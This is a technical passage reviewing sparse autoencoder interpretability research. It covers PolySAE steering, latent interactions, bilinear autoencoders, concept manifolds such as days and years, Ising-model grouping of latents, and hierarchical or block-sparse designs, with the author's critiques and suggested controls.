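PolySAE's steering results are impressive. With latents for Canada and oil, PolySAE made GPT-2 complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the standard autoencoder gave "Trans Mountain". For 21 of 27 such concepts, PolySAE raised the rank of the intended word more than the standard autoencoder did. However, the experiment added only the two latents' ordinary directions and left out the product term. The results are therefore good evidence that PolySAE learns better directions, but they don't test the learned interactions. Adding the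 product's direction by itself would test those.

### Interactions in a network's behaviour

Latents can have non-additive effects on the network's behaviour even when the decoder is additive, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured these effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them from the activation, and recorded how the network's output changed. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a model to 256 of them, and tested whether it could rank the other 128 from largest effect to smallest.

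Across three networks and six behaviours, the predictions of a model that added up the effects of single latents had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the true effects. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised the correlation in all 18 settings, to an average of 0.996.

Ma and colleagues included a control that PolySAE lacks. They replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-latent terms, which kept the number of parameters the same. The pair terms predicted better in every setting, so extra flexibility does not explain the gain.

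They also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same space. The additive model then fitted worse in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the typical share of variation it left unexplained rose from 2% to 12%. The latents learned by the sparse autoencoders are therefore a better basis for describing behaviour than arbitrary directions in the same subspace.

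Steering is much less additive. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.59 for the additive model and 0.78 with pair terms. Testing such directions one at a time could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect. All these interactions arise in the layers after the autoencoder, not from couplings in the distribution of the latents, and they depend on the behaviour measured.

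### Latents that are quadratic

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the products in the encoder instead. Each latent multiplies two weighted sums of the activation:

f(x) = (l·x)(r·x).

The interactions are therefore between coordinates of the activation, not between latents. In a plane, one such latent can compute x1² and another x2². Their sum equals 1 exactly on the unit circle, so together they can describe a circle. A ReLU latent, by contrast, can only be active on one side of a line. A disadvantage is that x and −x always give the same latents.

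The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates, which is over a million numbers for an activation x with 1,024 dimensions. It doesn't have to compute these products explicitly, because the squared error depends only on the latents, the length of x and the overlaps between latents. The overlap of latents i and j is (li·lj)(ri·rj).

The decoder uses the same weights as the encoder, and latents have no cutoff. Without a sparsity penalty, the method is therefore close to PCA on the products, except that each latent must be a product of two weighted sums. This may explain why the overall reconstructions were much more stable than the individual latents. Autoencoders with different random seeds had overall reconstructions that were more than 99% similar. The similarity of individual latents was only 0.5 to 0.6 between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, while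 comparing an autoencoder with itself gives 0.65 to 0.8.

Dooms and Gauderis looked for curved concepts by combining ten latents that work closely together and finding the three directions in activation space that matter most to the combination. They plotted the activations along these directions. In a small Qwen model, the first digits of years formed a circle, different senses of "new" formed a triangle, and subordinating conjunctions formed a cluster along a straight line. They inspected about 50 candidates and showed the most interesting ones. Most concepts looked linear, although about half of the plots had some nonlinear structure.

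The plots need a control because they show only the quarter of the activations on which the combined latent is strongest. Even if the activations formed a round cloud with no structure, keeping only the points with a large x1² + x2² would leave a ring. Dooms and Gauderis warn that selecting the top activations can create an illusory gap. Running the same procedure on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show which shapes are real.

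Reconstruction scores cannot settle this because, as with Matching Pursuit, a more flexible method can reconstruct better without finding the true features. After an approximate correction for the different targets, bilinear autoencoders reconstructed the products better than a TopK autoencoder in most layers, but they were trained to do so. A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), reports that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models and that combined latents consistently reduce reconstruction error.

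### How latents divide a curved concept

Standard autoencoders also have to represent curved concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plots activations of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that differ in one quantity. Days of the week form a circle, and years form a helix. These shapes affect the network's output. Moving an activation step by step from one typical value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the predicted words smoothly.

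They call such a shape a manifold and model an activation as the sum of a few points, each on its own manifold. An autoencoder can represent a manifold in three ways:

| Regime | Latents for the days of the week | Latents on together? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few latents whose directions span the circle's plane | Yes, for every day |
| Shattering | One latent for each day or small group of days | Rarely |
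| Dilution | Many overlapping latents, several for each day | Some pairs are, others are not |

Only capture gives a compact description of the whole concept. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs if the autoencoder reconstructs well, a small group of its directions spans the manifold's space, and the directions do not overlap too much. The limit on overlap is equivalent to the one in Donoho and Elad's theorem. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search for the latents. In a trained autoencoder, latents cannot be negative, so representing a full circle around the origin takes at least three directions, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane.

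The researchers first planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point combined four of them, and the autoencoders had 512 latents. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when more were active, the representation became diluted. Even four active latents allow only one for each manifold present, which is too few to reproduce every point on a circle.

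On Llama, they trained five autoencoder designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and none captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they conclude that current autoencoders are in the diluted regime. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so switched on every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

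This helps explain why dictionaries differ so much between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues found that directions were only weakly similar across autoencoders, but that the autoencoders' latents represented the positions of points on a given manifold very similarly. That fits the earlier finding that unstable latents can lie in a stable subspace.

### An Ising model of the latents

Bhalla and colleagues try to find groups of latents that share a manifold without knowing the concept in advance. They reduce each latent to a spin, which is +1 if the latent is on and −1 if it is off, and fit an Ising model to the spins. The model has a field for each latent, which accounts for how often it is on, and a coupling for each pair. They fit it by pseudolikelihood, which predicts each spin from all the others. They then use an algorithm to group latents with strong couplings of either sign, and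 keep only the groups whose values vary in a few dimensions.

The sign of a coupling suggests which regime applies. Suppose that, among 1,000 tokens on which all other latents have the same values, the latents for Monday and Tuesday are each on alone 50 times, both on once and both off 899 times. The log-ratio formula gives J = ¼ ln(1 × 899 / (50 × 50)) ≈ −0.26, which is negative, as expected from shattering. If they were on together 45 times, each on alone five times and both off 945 times, J would be about 1.9, which suggests capture. Dilution produces a mixture of signs.

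This puts a probabilistic model with explicit interactions on top of a sparse autoencoder, which makes up for part of what the autoencoder's independent prior leaves out. But a coupling between latents need not correspond to an interaction in the process that produced the activations. Latents for two days are coupled because both depend on which day the text mentions, and that variable is missing from the model. Leaving out the middle spin couples the ends of the chain in the same way. In this case the common cause is what the researchers want to find, but the latents for two separate concepts, such as doctors and hospitals, can also be directly coupled if texts often mention them together.

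The autoencoder can also create couplings. TopK always keeps exactly k latents on, so the state of any one latent follows from the states of all the others. Even if the features were independent, turning one latent on would mean turning another off, so the fitted model would tend to contain negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues rely on a theorem that a zero coupling means conditional independence, but the theorem requires every combination of spins to have a positive probability, and TopK makes most combinations impossible. Their main test on Llama used BatchTopK, which is less affected because the number of active latents varies from token to token. Fitting the same Ising model to the latents of an autoencoder trained on synthetic data with independent features would show how many couplings come from the method alone.

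### How well do the couplings regroup latents?

On the planted manifolds, the couplings grouped the latents correctly when roughly 8 to 16 were active, but the groups were less clear with fewer or more active latents. Decoding each group separately reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold.

The evidence from Llama is more limited. Bhalla and colleagues chose three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity between latents. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while the similarity of directions and the ordinary correlation of activations did not. However, the conditional probability of one latent being on when another is on worked about as well as the Ising model. Nine latents give only 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept, so the test can hardly show whether removing indirect correlations helps.

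The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The researchers consider regrouping possible but unreliable, mainly because many latents respond to more than one thing.

A group can also be statistically real without having a function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) applied a similar Ising method to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Xu then removed each group of heads and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random groups of the same size. The groups passed this test in two ordinary language models, with two kinds of text each.

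In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, one group stood out clearly from what random divisions of the data produced, yet removing it improved the model's predictions. The passes also depend partly on prior knowledge, because Xu used known labels for the heads to choose which groups to test. It would be sensible to try the same removal test next on groups of autoencoder latents.

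### Building the groups into the autoencoder

Bhalla and colleagues would prefer methods that look for manifolds from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes block sparsity, which groups latents into blocks and lets only a few blocks be active for each data point. The paper argues that this is the right assumption if each activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional manifolds. Block sparsity alone does not determine the directions within a block, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active blocks.

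*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each main latent has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the main latent is on and adds a single more specific latent. On Gemma 2-2B, a latent for marriage had more specific latents for engagement and divorce. The design reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK autoencoder, but its many additional latents make it more expressive, so this doesn't establish that the network uses the same hierarchy. The dependence of specific latents on their main latent isn't evidence either, because the design imposes it on any data. Training the autoencoder on planted features, once with a hierarchy and once without, would show whether it can distinguish the two cases.
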